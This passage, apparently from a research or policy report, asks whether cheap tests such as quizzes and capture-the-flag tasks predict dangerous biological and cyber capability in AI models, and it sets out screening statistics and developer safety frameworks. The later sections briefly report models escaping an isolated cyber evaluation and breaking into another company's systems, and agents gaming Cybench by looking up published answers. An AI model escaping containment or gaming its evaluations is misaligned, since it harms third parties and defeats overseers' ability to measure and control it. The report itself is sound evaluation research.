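| Resistance and severity | 0.33 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and testing three pairs at once raises that threshold. None of the three correlations reaches it. The intervals are so wide that the true relationships could be anything from absent to strong. Jin and colleagues claim only that the three scores do not duplicate one another.

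Comparing individual models supports that claim better than the correlations do. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 on resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. An evaluator who knew only their knowledge scores would have had no reason to expect that 30-point gap.

The weakest models also account for most of the correlation between knowledge and resistance. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlation is close to zero among the eight models with the most knowledge. The other four, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, had less knowledge and mostly low resistance, so including them makes the two scores appear related.

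### Why knowledge does not predict safeguards

Resistance depends partly on a company's product choices, such as how much to train the model to refuse and whether to add a filter. A company could add or remove a filter outside the model in a day without changing what the model knows. Three of the Claude Opus models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of exchanges, which Jin and colleagues attribute to such filtering. They counted an empty reply as successful resistance. When they used only the scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 gave at least one visible reply, its score fell from 89.9 to 72.8.

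The relationship between safeguards and ability had opposite directions in the two studies. In the 2024 study, more capable models did somewhat worse on the three tests of safeguards (−0.28 to −0.43). In the newer study, more knowledgeable models did better (0.56). The tests and models also differed, so the change can't be attributed to time alone. But an evaluator who used the 2024 relationship to rank the 12 commercial models would have predicted the wrong order.

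BenchPress, the large table of public benchmark scores, has one column called Safety, taken from a collection of tests known as OLMES. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that this column was among the five with the smallest weight on the general component. This is another hint, but a weak one, because a small weight can have many causes. The same five columns include a very hard mathematics contest and a test of reading documents.

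Jin and colleagues describe all three of their scores as parts of a model's "dangerous capability". For a threshold decision it is better to treat them separately, because a capability threshold concerns what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and resistance measures how likely they are to fail. The low correlation between knowledge and resistance is therefore no evidence against using cheap tests to predict capability, but it does mean that an evaluator has to test safeguards directly and retest them whenever the company changes them.

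### A doubtful measure of severity

Severity is more like a capability than resistance is, because a model needs some skill to write a usable answer. Even so, severity's correlation with knowledge was only 0.47, perhaps partly because of how the answers were marked.

All 12 models scored between 69 and 78 on severity. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 44% of the chemistry questions correctly (guessing would give 25%) and GPT-5.5 answered 80%, but their severity scores were close, at 69.6 and 72.8. The marking scheme gives higher scores to answers that are complete and look practical. A weak model can write such an answer and get the science wrong, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, may miss the errors when marking it.

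Three human experts checked 50 of the answers. Their scores averaged 18 points lower than the AI model's, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63. Five other AI models marked a sample of the answers, and their combined ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.78 with the original ranking. Random disagreement of that size would lower a true correlation of about 0.53 to the observed 0.47, so it explains little of the gap. A marking scheme that doesn't catch factual errors could explain much more, since every AI marker might miss the same ones.

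The study also multiplies severity by the share of questions a model answers to estimate the expected harm per question. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the lowest knowledge score of the 12 models but ranks third highest on this measure, because it answered every question. The rank correlation between knowledge and expected harm, calculated from the published scores, is −0.25. Given the doubts about severity, this ranking does not show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is more dangerous than GPT-5.5, but it illustrates how much refusals can affect a test of a finished product. In these data, expected harm was strongly correlated with the share of unanswered questions (−0.92) and hardly at all with severity (−0.16).

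### One knowledge test in place of another

A cheap test succeeds most clearly within the knowledge score. Most of the 3,773 questions cover ordinary science, and only 304 concern a specific hazard, such as toxicology. Of these, 138 are more closely connected to causing harm. The 12 models' ranking on the 304 hazard questions correlated at 0.93 with their ranking on all 3,773.

The published scores also make it possible to calculate the correlation for the 138 questions, and for the stronger models alone.

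| Questions compared with the full set | All 12 models | Eight most knowledgeable models |
|---|---|---|
| 304 on specific hazards | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 138 with a closer connection to harm | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The agreement weakens as the questions become more hazardous and the models more alike. Some of this drop is noise, because a model's score on 138 questions has a standard error of about four points and the eight strongest models span only 13 points. But the drop is large enough that a general science quiz would be a poor way to choose between the best models.

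Scores on the full set of questions also overstate how much some models know about hazards. Kimi K3 fell from 82% on all the questions to 67% on the 138, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 80% to 78% and moved from fourth place to first. Subtracting the same number of points from every model's general score would make the estimate too high for Kimi K3, too low for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or both.

Of the 304 hazard questions, 265 are about chemistry and only 39 are about biology, which tends to worry developers most. The correlation of 0.93 therefore mainly reflects results on chemistry questions.

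A cheap knowledge test can therefore stand in for another knowledge test for sorting models into broad groups. This could save evaluators from writing and handling large numbers of hazardous questions. It would reduce running costs only slightly, because both tests are quizzes, which are already cheap to run.

### From one dangerous subject to another

In the same data, the 12 models' knowledge rankings in biology and chemistry have a correlation of about 0.70. This is close to the 0.71 we would expect from the 2024 figures if general ability were the only link between the two subjects. The match may be a coincidence, because it depends heavily on one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ranks second in chemistry but ninth in biology. Without it, the correlation would be 0.86.

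Models' resistance scores in biology and chemistry have a correlation of 0.89, which is stronger than the correlation between their knowledge scores. This may be because companies apply much the same training and filters to both subjects. Claude Opus 4 was one exception, scoring 97 for resistance in biology and 82 in chemistry even though it knew chemistry better. Only three of the 12 models had stronger safeguards in the subject they knew more about. Jin and colleagues conclude that auditing one subject cannot replace auditing the other.

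Cybersecurity is further from biology than chemistry is, so it would be a harder test of whether results carry over. The researchers tested three of their models on cybersecurity, using a 75-question quiz and 16 practical scenarios. All three scored at least 98.7% on the quiz, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2023, so the quiz is too easy to distinguish between newer models. Their resistance scores ranged from 32 to 61, but three models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

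The BenchPress table contains a harder cyber test, CyberGym, in which a model uses tools on more than 1,500 tasks involving weaknesses in real software. The second component has coding at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. CyberGym is among the five benchmarks furthest towards the mathematics end, next to two mathematics contests. This is surprising because finding a weakness in software seems much more like coding than like competition mathematics, and an evaluator who needed a cheap stand-in for CyberGym would probably have tried a coding quiz first.

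The age of the benchmarks may explain some of it. Both mathematics contests took place in 2026, so few older models have scores on them, while the coding collections at the other end include some older and easier benchmarks. The result is also less certain because Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to estimate more than three quarters of the table before calculating the components. CyberGym's position is a reason to check a coding quiz against CyberGym before relying on the quiz, but it is not enough to show that mathematics would be a better choice.

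There is little data on how different kinds of dangerous capability relate to one another. The biology and chemistry figures both come from one study of 12 models, and the two fields are closely related. The figures that connect biology with cybersecurity come from multiple-choice quizzes taken by models from 2024 or earlier. None of this evidence gives a usable correlation between, for example, a biological uplift trial and an agent's success at breaking into a network.

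### Domains that improve at different speeds

Even when two abilities are correlated across many models, one can change from one release to the next without the other changing. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, released six months apart, had almost the same overall accuracy on the knowledge questions, 78.1% and 78.5%.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 84.7% | 78.4% |
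| Chemistry | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| All questions | 78.1% | 78.5% |

An evaluator who looked only at the total would have seen no change and might have decided that the new model did not need a fresh chemistry evaluation. The differences are too big to be noise, since each subject has more than 1,800 questions. They may not reflect knowledge, though, because the test measures what a model discloses. New safeguards that stopped the model from answering some biology questions would also lower its score.

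Larger trends can diverge in the same way. Epoch AI's index of general capability stayed close to its earlier trend in 2026. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cybersecurity results above its own earlier trends. This suggests cyber ability was growing faster than expected from general ability, so an evaluator who relied on the general index might have scheduled the next cyber evaluation too late.

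But the two trends use different scales, so the comparison is inconclusive. Suppose the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete doubled with every 10 points on a general index. If the index rose 10 points a year, task length would grow from one hour to two, four and then eight. The index would rise in a straight line while task length curved upward, even though a single ability was behind both. A stronger sign that cyber ability was separating from general ability would be a change in the relationship between the two measures, such as task length starting to double every five points. Evaluators would need to run both tests on the same models over several years to detect such a change.

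In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models with the best closed models on cyber tasks and cautioned that the gap it found does not apply to other abilities. A government that used this gap to estimate when open-weight models would reach a dangerous level in biology could arrive at a date that is too early or too late.

### One threshold crossed and another not

A developer can also reach different conclusions about the same model in different domains. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it took the precaution of treating the system as having reached its "High" capability level, one below "Critical", in biology and chemistry, but not in cybersecurity.

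A split result like this does not prove that the two abilities are separate, because the thresholds may require different levels of ability. Suppose one general ability determines both, and a model becomes hazardous in biology at 60 points and in cybersecurity at 75. A model with 70 points would cross only the biology threshold, even though the two abilities were perfectly correlated.

In that case, a cheap general test would work very well as long as the evaluator used a different cut-off for each domain. The evaluator would need calibration models above and below each threshold to find those cut-offs. There may be no models above the highest thresholds, because the evaluator is trying to identify the first model to cross them.

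## Does a high score on a proxy task predict real dangerous ability?

Evaluators have to rely on proxy tasks to judge whether a model could carry out an attack or help a person do so. In biology and cybersecurity, these range from cheap quizzes to long practical exercises that are much closer to a real attack. A cheap proxy is useful if it predicts results on the more realistic tasks.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

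The cheapest proxy in biology is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which was designed to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. Its creators wrote questions about topics that lead up to the dangerous information, lie close to it or form a component of it, and removed anything sensitive or under export control (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A model with a high score knows the science around a weapon, but the score is weak evidence that it could guide someone through making one.

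The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work because it asks about methods and failed experiments. In one format, the model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Guessing true or false for each statement would get one question in 16 right with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten, so a score of 30% means much more here than on a four-choice quiz. Still, a developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The developer used only the 107 of 279 questions that have no images, so its result isn't comparable with a score on the whole test.

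ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot written laboratory procedures. In this kind of test, the designers plant a critical mistake in a procedure and the model has to identify the step responsible (*BenchBench-Protocol*, 2026). *LABBench2* (2026) reports that ProtocolQA's questions were very difficult for models in 2024, and presents a harder successor with longer and more complex procedures.

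### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The next step up is physical laboratory work, which the Active Site trial tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in full. The 153 novices were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

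The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was accurate pipetting, the three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus, and the last was measuring RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

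The trial was still a proxy, because the virus was harmless, the tasks did not feed into one another as they would in a real project, and nobody had to obtain supplies or set up a laboratory. But it was a good check on the written tests, because the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on the VCT and ProtocolQA, and because the developers' safety classifiers, which block hazardous requests, were switched off.

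Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. I calculated some of the percentages below from the published differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
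| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **Core sequence (middle three tasks)** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest result was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group completed that task (P = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result is suggestive at best.

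After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit.

The researchers also split the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps. Each of 21 steps was reached by more people in the AI group than in the other group. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted as reaching the earlier ones.

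### Larger gains on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) again tested novices with or without AI models, using written and computer-based problems. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation, but the gains were far larger.

| Written test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI models | Experts, no AI models |
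|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The summary describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. If accuracy starts at 5%, multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises it to about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. Converted the same way, the 95% interval is about 2.4 to 5.3 times, which barely overlaps with the laboratory interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

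The comparison is rough, partly because ten people without a science background answered all the short written questions, while 47 others did the longer programming tasks. Also, the baseline success rate in cell culture was 55%, so it could not have increased by a factor of 3.6. Baseline success on the harder laboratory tasks was low enough to allow a gain that large, but none appeared.

One written task also showed no benefit. Novices designing a virology experiment scored 53% with AI models and 58% without. Everyone had the scientific paper that explained the method, so Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had little to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

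### Explaining the gap

Written tests may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory, because the experts who write the questions have already picked out the relevant facts and used the correct technical terms. A novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before the model can help. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

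Participants lacked manual skill, but the models also gave them bad advice. Molecular cloning involves choosing DNA fragments and reagents, which a model can do on paper, and the models often got this wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The researchers had used cloning benchmarks to select the models, so even the best available scores did not guarantee good advice.

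The trial may also have been too small. Its designers expected completion rates for the core sequence of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that at the actual base rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. However, a 3.6-fold gain would have raised completion to about 24%, well outside the interval for the core sequence. Low statistical power therefore explains why the trial could not rule out a real benefit, but not why the benefit was so much smaller than on paper.

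Poor use of the models is another possible cause. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the work often depended on how cells looked. In the written study, models alone often outscored novices using them. Some participants in that study had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, whereas the laboratory group received a four-hour course. However, laboratory participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful in cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), though the interval is too wide to rule out a large effect.

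Finally, models have improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors when analysing sequences, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

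More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. All of them make a VCT score a poor estimate of how much a model helps a novice in the lab. Models with higher scores could still give novices more help, but a single trial in which participants switched freely between models can't test that. Five trials on successive generations of models would cost almost $10 million at Active Site's price and provide only five data points.

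### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

Cyber evaluations are easier to make realistic because a practice network can run the same software as a real one. The cheapest ones are again questions, such as ones about cryptography or how malicious software behaves. Capture-the-flag tasks are the next cheapest. In these, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so marking costs almost nothing.

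Specialists disagree about how much these tasks reveal. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls them "invaluable" for judging whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) finds that they only weakly reflect realistic break-in tests, in which the attacker has to explore a confusing target, decide where to concentrate and discard false leads. Both views can be right, because a task with one known weakness can test whether a model is able to exploit it without testing whether the model could have found it. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) lists other skills that the tasks leave out, such as staying hidden and moving from one machine to the next (lateral movement).

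A cyber range is a practice network where the model has to link many such steps. AISI built one called The Last Ones, where the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

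This difference had not shown up on the shorter tasks. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, but UC Today, a technology news site, notes that Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models did about as well. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on tasks at the expert level, the hardest, which no model could complete before April 2025. Scores on short tasks and on the range have both risen over several years, but the easier tasks did little to distinguish the best models of spring 2026 from each other.

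Suppose a long attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each step, and one failure ends the attempt. Two models with similar scores on single tasks can then have very different chances of completing the attack.

| Success rate on a single step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A test of 50 single steps has a standard error of about four percentage points at a 90% success rate, so it could not reliably distinguish the first two rows. On the real range, a model can retry a failed step, which makes success more likely than the calculation implies, but one especially hard step can also stop it completely. The calculation therefore can't predict a model's result on the range from its capture-the-flag score.

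In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, if the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least this much nearly one time in five by chance. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version never completed it, and the later one did so in three of ten attempts.

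### Practice networks and real ones

Even a complete attack on one of these ranges is a proxy for a real one. The model starts with access to the network, no one defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

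Defenders make a large difference to how often attacks succeed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended practice networks. Adding AI agents as defenders lowered their success rates to between 0% and 55%. Some defences kept every flag from the attacker for as little as $1.31 a session. Network size also matters. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested attackers on 1,148 automatically generated practice networks and found them much better at the first break-in than at carrying an attack through several machines.

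CSIS recounts an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cyber evaluation, exploited a previously unknown weakness and broke into the working systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This confirms that some models can carry out a multi-step attack on a real company, not just on a practice network. It does not show how well scores on practice networks predict that ability, because it was one incident, not a planned comparison. Biology has no similar evidence, so its proxies are harder to check.

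### What a pass or a failure reveals

Failing a proxy task is more informative than passing it. If every route to a harm requires a certain step, a model that truly cannot do that step cannot cause the harm alone, but a model that can do it may still fail at another step.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and evaluators give all 1,000 an easy test of a necessary step. Of the dangerous models, 98% pass, as do 70% of the harmless ones.

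| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Pass | 196 | 560 | 26% |
| Fail | 4 | 240 | 1.6% |

Passing the proxy task barely changes the estimate, while failing it reduces the estimate by more than nine tenths. AISI's early results fit this pattern. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. This was good evidence that they could not complete a 32-step attack, but solving the beginner tasks would not have shown that they could.

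A pass may not even show that the model can do the step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents that found the exact answers in solutions published online while taking Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. The automatic marking counted this as hacking skill, although the agents had searched for the answers. Evaluators can catch this by reading the record of what the agent did, but that makes the test more expensive.

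### Tests at their ceiling

As models improve, more of them pass an easy test, so it becomes less useful even for ruling models out. If all 1,000 models in the example passed, 20% of those passing would be dangerous, the same share as before the test. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Several proxies are nearly saturated. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores for four openly available models. Three scored between 83% and 86%, with margins of error of about two points, so the test hardly separates them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation. AISI expects that undefended cyber ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the latest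 models had already saturated AISI's test environment by May 2026.

When a test no longer separates models, evaluators usually write a harder one, as happened with ProtocolQA. The new test can separate models again, but its scores are on a new scale, so any link that evaluators had established between the old test and a costly one no longer applies. To establish another, they have to run both the new test and the costly one on the same models.

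### When a failure is misleading

A failure is evidence of safety only if the model cannot do the step, and weak elicitation can make a capable model fail. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that results rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing power models could use during the attack, with no limit observed. An evaluator who stops a run early to save money may therefore record a failure where an attacker who let the model run longer would succeed. If weak elicitation caused a quarter of the models that should have passed the easy test to fail it, 53 of the 433 models that failed would be dangerous, or 12% instead of 1.6%.

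Refusals can also lower a model's score, which could make it look incapable when a user could still get the answers from it. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on the virology design task, they counted a refusal as a score of zero. But almost 90% of the novices who used models in their study gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

Better tools can also turn a failure into a success without any change to the model. A chatbot that writes incorrect DNA sequences might do much better with software that checks them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that such additions can make a system more capable than the model alone, and can even lead it to give help that the model alone would refuse. A failed test is therefore evidence only about the model with the tools it had in that test.

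Why a model fails also matters. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial controls. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since an attacker who already had access to those controls would not need the steps that stopped the model.

Attackers may also be able to bypass other steps. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, every successful move from one machine to another used login details, so a model that was poor at exploiting software flaws could still have spread through the network with stolen passwords. RAND observed one AI model continuing from another model's progress, which saved time and money. In biology, a trained scientist may already have the knowledge that a model lacks and need help only with something else, so a low WMDP score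 would be poor evidence that the model could not help that scientist.

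## When can a cheap test decide whether the full battery is run?

A developer can use a cheap test as a screen by clearing every model that scores below a cut-off and running the full battery on the rest. How many full batteries this avoids depends on how closely the two tests correlate and how much risk the developer accepts in a cleared model. The calculation below illustrates this with assumed numbers, except for one correlation, 0.73, which is Epoch AI's median for pairs of ordinary benchmarks.

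### The risk in a cleared model

Suppose evaluators standardize the scores on the cheap test and the full battery, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all models. Suppose also that the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r. A model counts as dangerous if it scores above 1.645 on the full battery, as 5% of models do.

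For a model with a cheap score of x, the best prediction of its costly score is rx, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The chance that the model is dangerous is

P = 1 − Φ((1.645 − rx) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If r is 0.90, a model one standard deviation above average on the cheap test has a predicted score on the full battery of 0.90 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.44. The danger line is then 1.71 typical errors above the prediction, so the model has about a 4% chance of being over it. If r is 0.73, the line is only 1.34 typical errors above the prediction, and the chance is about 9%.

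The developer can turn the formula around to find a cut-off. Suppose it wants every cleared model to have at most a 1% chance of being dangerous. One percent of a bell curve lies above 2.326, so the cut-off is

x = (1.645 − 2.326√(1 − r²)) / r

| Correlation | Cut-off on the cheap test | Models that need the full battery | Dangerous models missed, per 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 6 of 500 |
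| 0.73 | 0.08 | 47% | 12 of 500 |
| 0.50 | −0.74 | 77% | 11 of 500 |

The 1% limit applies to a model just below the cut-off. Most cleared models are much safer than that, so at a correlation of 0.90, about one cleared model in 1,400 is dangerous.

Whether 1% is the right limit depends on costs. If the battery would catch the danger, it is worth running when it costs less than the chance of danger multiplied by the cost of a miss. With the earlier figures of $1.9 million for a laboratory trial and an average of $100 million for a miss, it is worth running when the chance of danger is above 1.9%. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a miss might cost ten times as much, which would lower the limit to about 0.2%.

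The savings also depend on how capable the developer's models are. The table covers all models, including weak ones, which the screen clears most easily. Suppose a leading developer's models average one standard deviation above the mean on the cheap test, and their scores are half as spread out as those of models in general. With the same cut-offs, 73% of them would need the full battery if the correlation were 0.90, and 97% would if it were 0.73. A screen is therefore more useful to a government institute that has to check hundreds of models than to the company that makes the strongest ones.

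### Five kinds of danger

Suppose the same cheap test screens for five kinds of danger, each with its own costly test and its own line at 1.645. A model with a 1% chance of being over each line has up to a 5% chance of being over at least one. If the prediction errors are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

To bring the total miss rate back to 1%, the developer can allow a miss rate of only about 0.2% for each danger. The share of models that need the battery then rises from 24% to 33% at a correlation of 0.90, and from 47% to 67% at 0.73. These shares are slightly too high if the errors tend to occur together, because the same few models would then account for most of the misses.

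The cheap test is unlikely to correlate equally with all five dangers. If the correlation were 0.90 for four of them and only 0.50 for the fifth, a single cut-off strict enough for the fifth would send more than three quarters of models to the full battery. It would be cheaper to run the costly test for the fifth danger on every model and use the cheap test to screen for the other four.

### When the calibration is wrong

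The calculations so far assume that the developer knows the correlation exactly. In practice, the developer has to estimate it from calibration models. If 20 models show a correlation of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96. A developer who allowed for a correlation as low as 0.76 would have to run the full battery on 43% of models instead of 24%.

Suppose the developer sets its cut-off assuming a correlation of 0.90, but the true correlation is 0.73. A model just under the cut-off then has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the screen misses 68 of every 500 dangerous models instead of 6.

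The calibration can also fail when new models do better on the costly test than their scores on the cheap test predict. Predictions are prone to this error when the new models are stronger than those used for calibration. The next table gives the chance that a model just under the cut-off is dangerous.

| Costly scores compared with the prediction | Cut-off for a correlation of 0.90 | Cut-off for a correlation of 0.73 |
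|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1% | 1% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 12% | 6% |
| One standard deviation higher | 49% | 19% |

It takes a smaller unexpected error to make a screen with a higher correlation fail, because its more precise predictions let the developer set the cut-off closer to the danger line. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of half a standard deviation is only 10 points. A high correlation among old models can therefore lead a developer to take more risk with a new one.

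### Rules now in use

Three leading developers and some governments already use cheap signals to decide how much testing or oversight a model gets. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety part of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Source of the rule | Cheap signal | What the signal decides |
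|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | automated tests with cut-offs set in advance | whether a model may have reached a threshold and needs closer study |
| Anthropic | a judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" | whether the model gets its own risk analysis between regular reports |
| Google DeepMind | size, origin and general benchmark scores, sometimes followed by light danger tests | whether a new version of a model gets another full assessment |
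| EU code of practice | benchmark scores close to those of a model that already complies | whether outside evaluators have to test the model |
| EU and California law | computing power used in training | whether the rules for the most advanced models apply |

None of these rules gives an error rate for its cheap signal, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous models it would clear.

OpenAI introduced its two tiers of testing in 2025. It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated evaluations that could keep up. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, experts still carry out "deep dives", but less often. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for further evaluation.

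OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had finished studying the model more closely. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence about Astra as one reason to strengthen the company's monitoring and containment. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that further evaluations had put Astra at the Critical level. If a developer takes precautions after an early warning, a delay in the full battery matters less.

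Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. By November, OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). More reviews per model make cheap tests more attractive, but they also create more chances for a bad cut-off to cause harm.

Google DeepMind describes its screening in the most detail. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The company screens only later versions. It first checks whether a version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, based on features such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It may then run lighter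 forms of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the critical level. Screening later versions makes sense because they usually resemble a model that has already had the full assessment.

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The company may move a threshold if a model reaches it but turns out to be far from the critical level, or if models improve so quickly that the safety buffer looks too small.

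Moving a cut-off after a false alarm is reasonable. But a developer soon discovers false alarms, because every alarm leads to the full battery, and it may never discover a miss, because a cleared model skips those tests. A developer that adjusts its cut-off only in response to the errors it finds will therefore tend to make it more lenient over time.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. It also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models as a group, so a model may not get a full analysis of its own.

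The developer can also decide that its evidence is too weak to clear a model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this judgment was becoming difficult to make and more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5.

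Under the EU code, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company runs lighter evaluations at certain trigger points in development but must still complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. However, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company can avoid evaluation by independent outsiders if it shows, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

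Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of similar safety. Jin and colleagues' data included two models with nearly equal knowledge scores but very different safeguards. The formula above also implies that if two models have the same score on the cheap test but are otherwise unrelated, one model's battery result doesn't improve the prediction for the other. It helps only if the models also share something that affects danger, such as their training data or safeguards.

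### Computing power as a screen

The easiest signal to obtain is the amount of computing power used to train a model. The developer knows it without testing the model, and poor prompts can't lower it as they can a test score.

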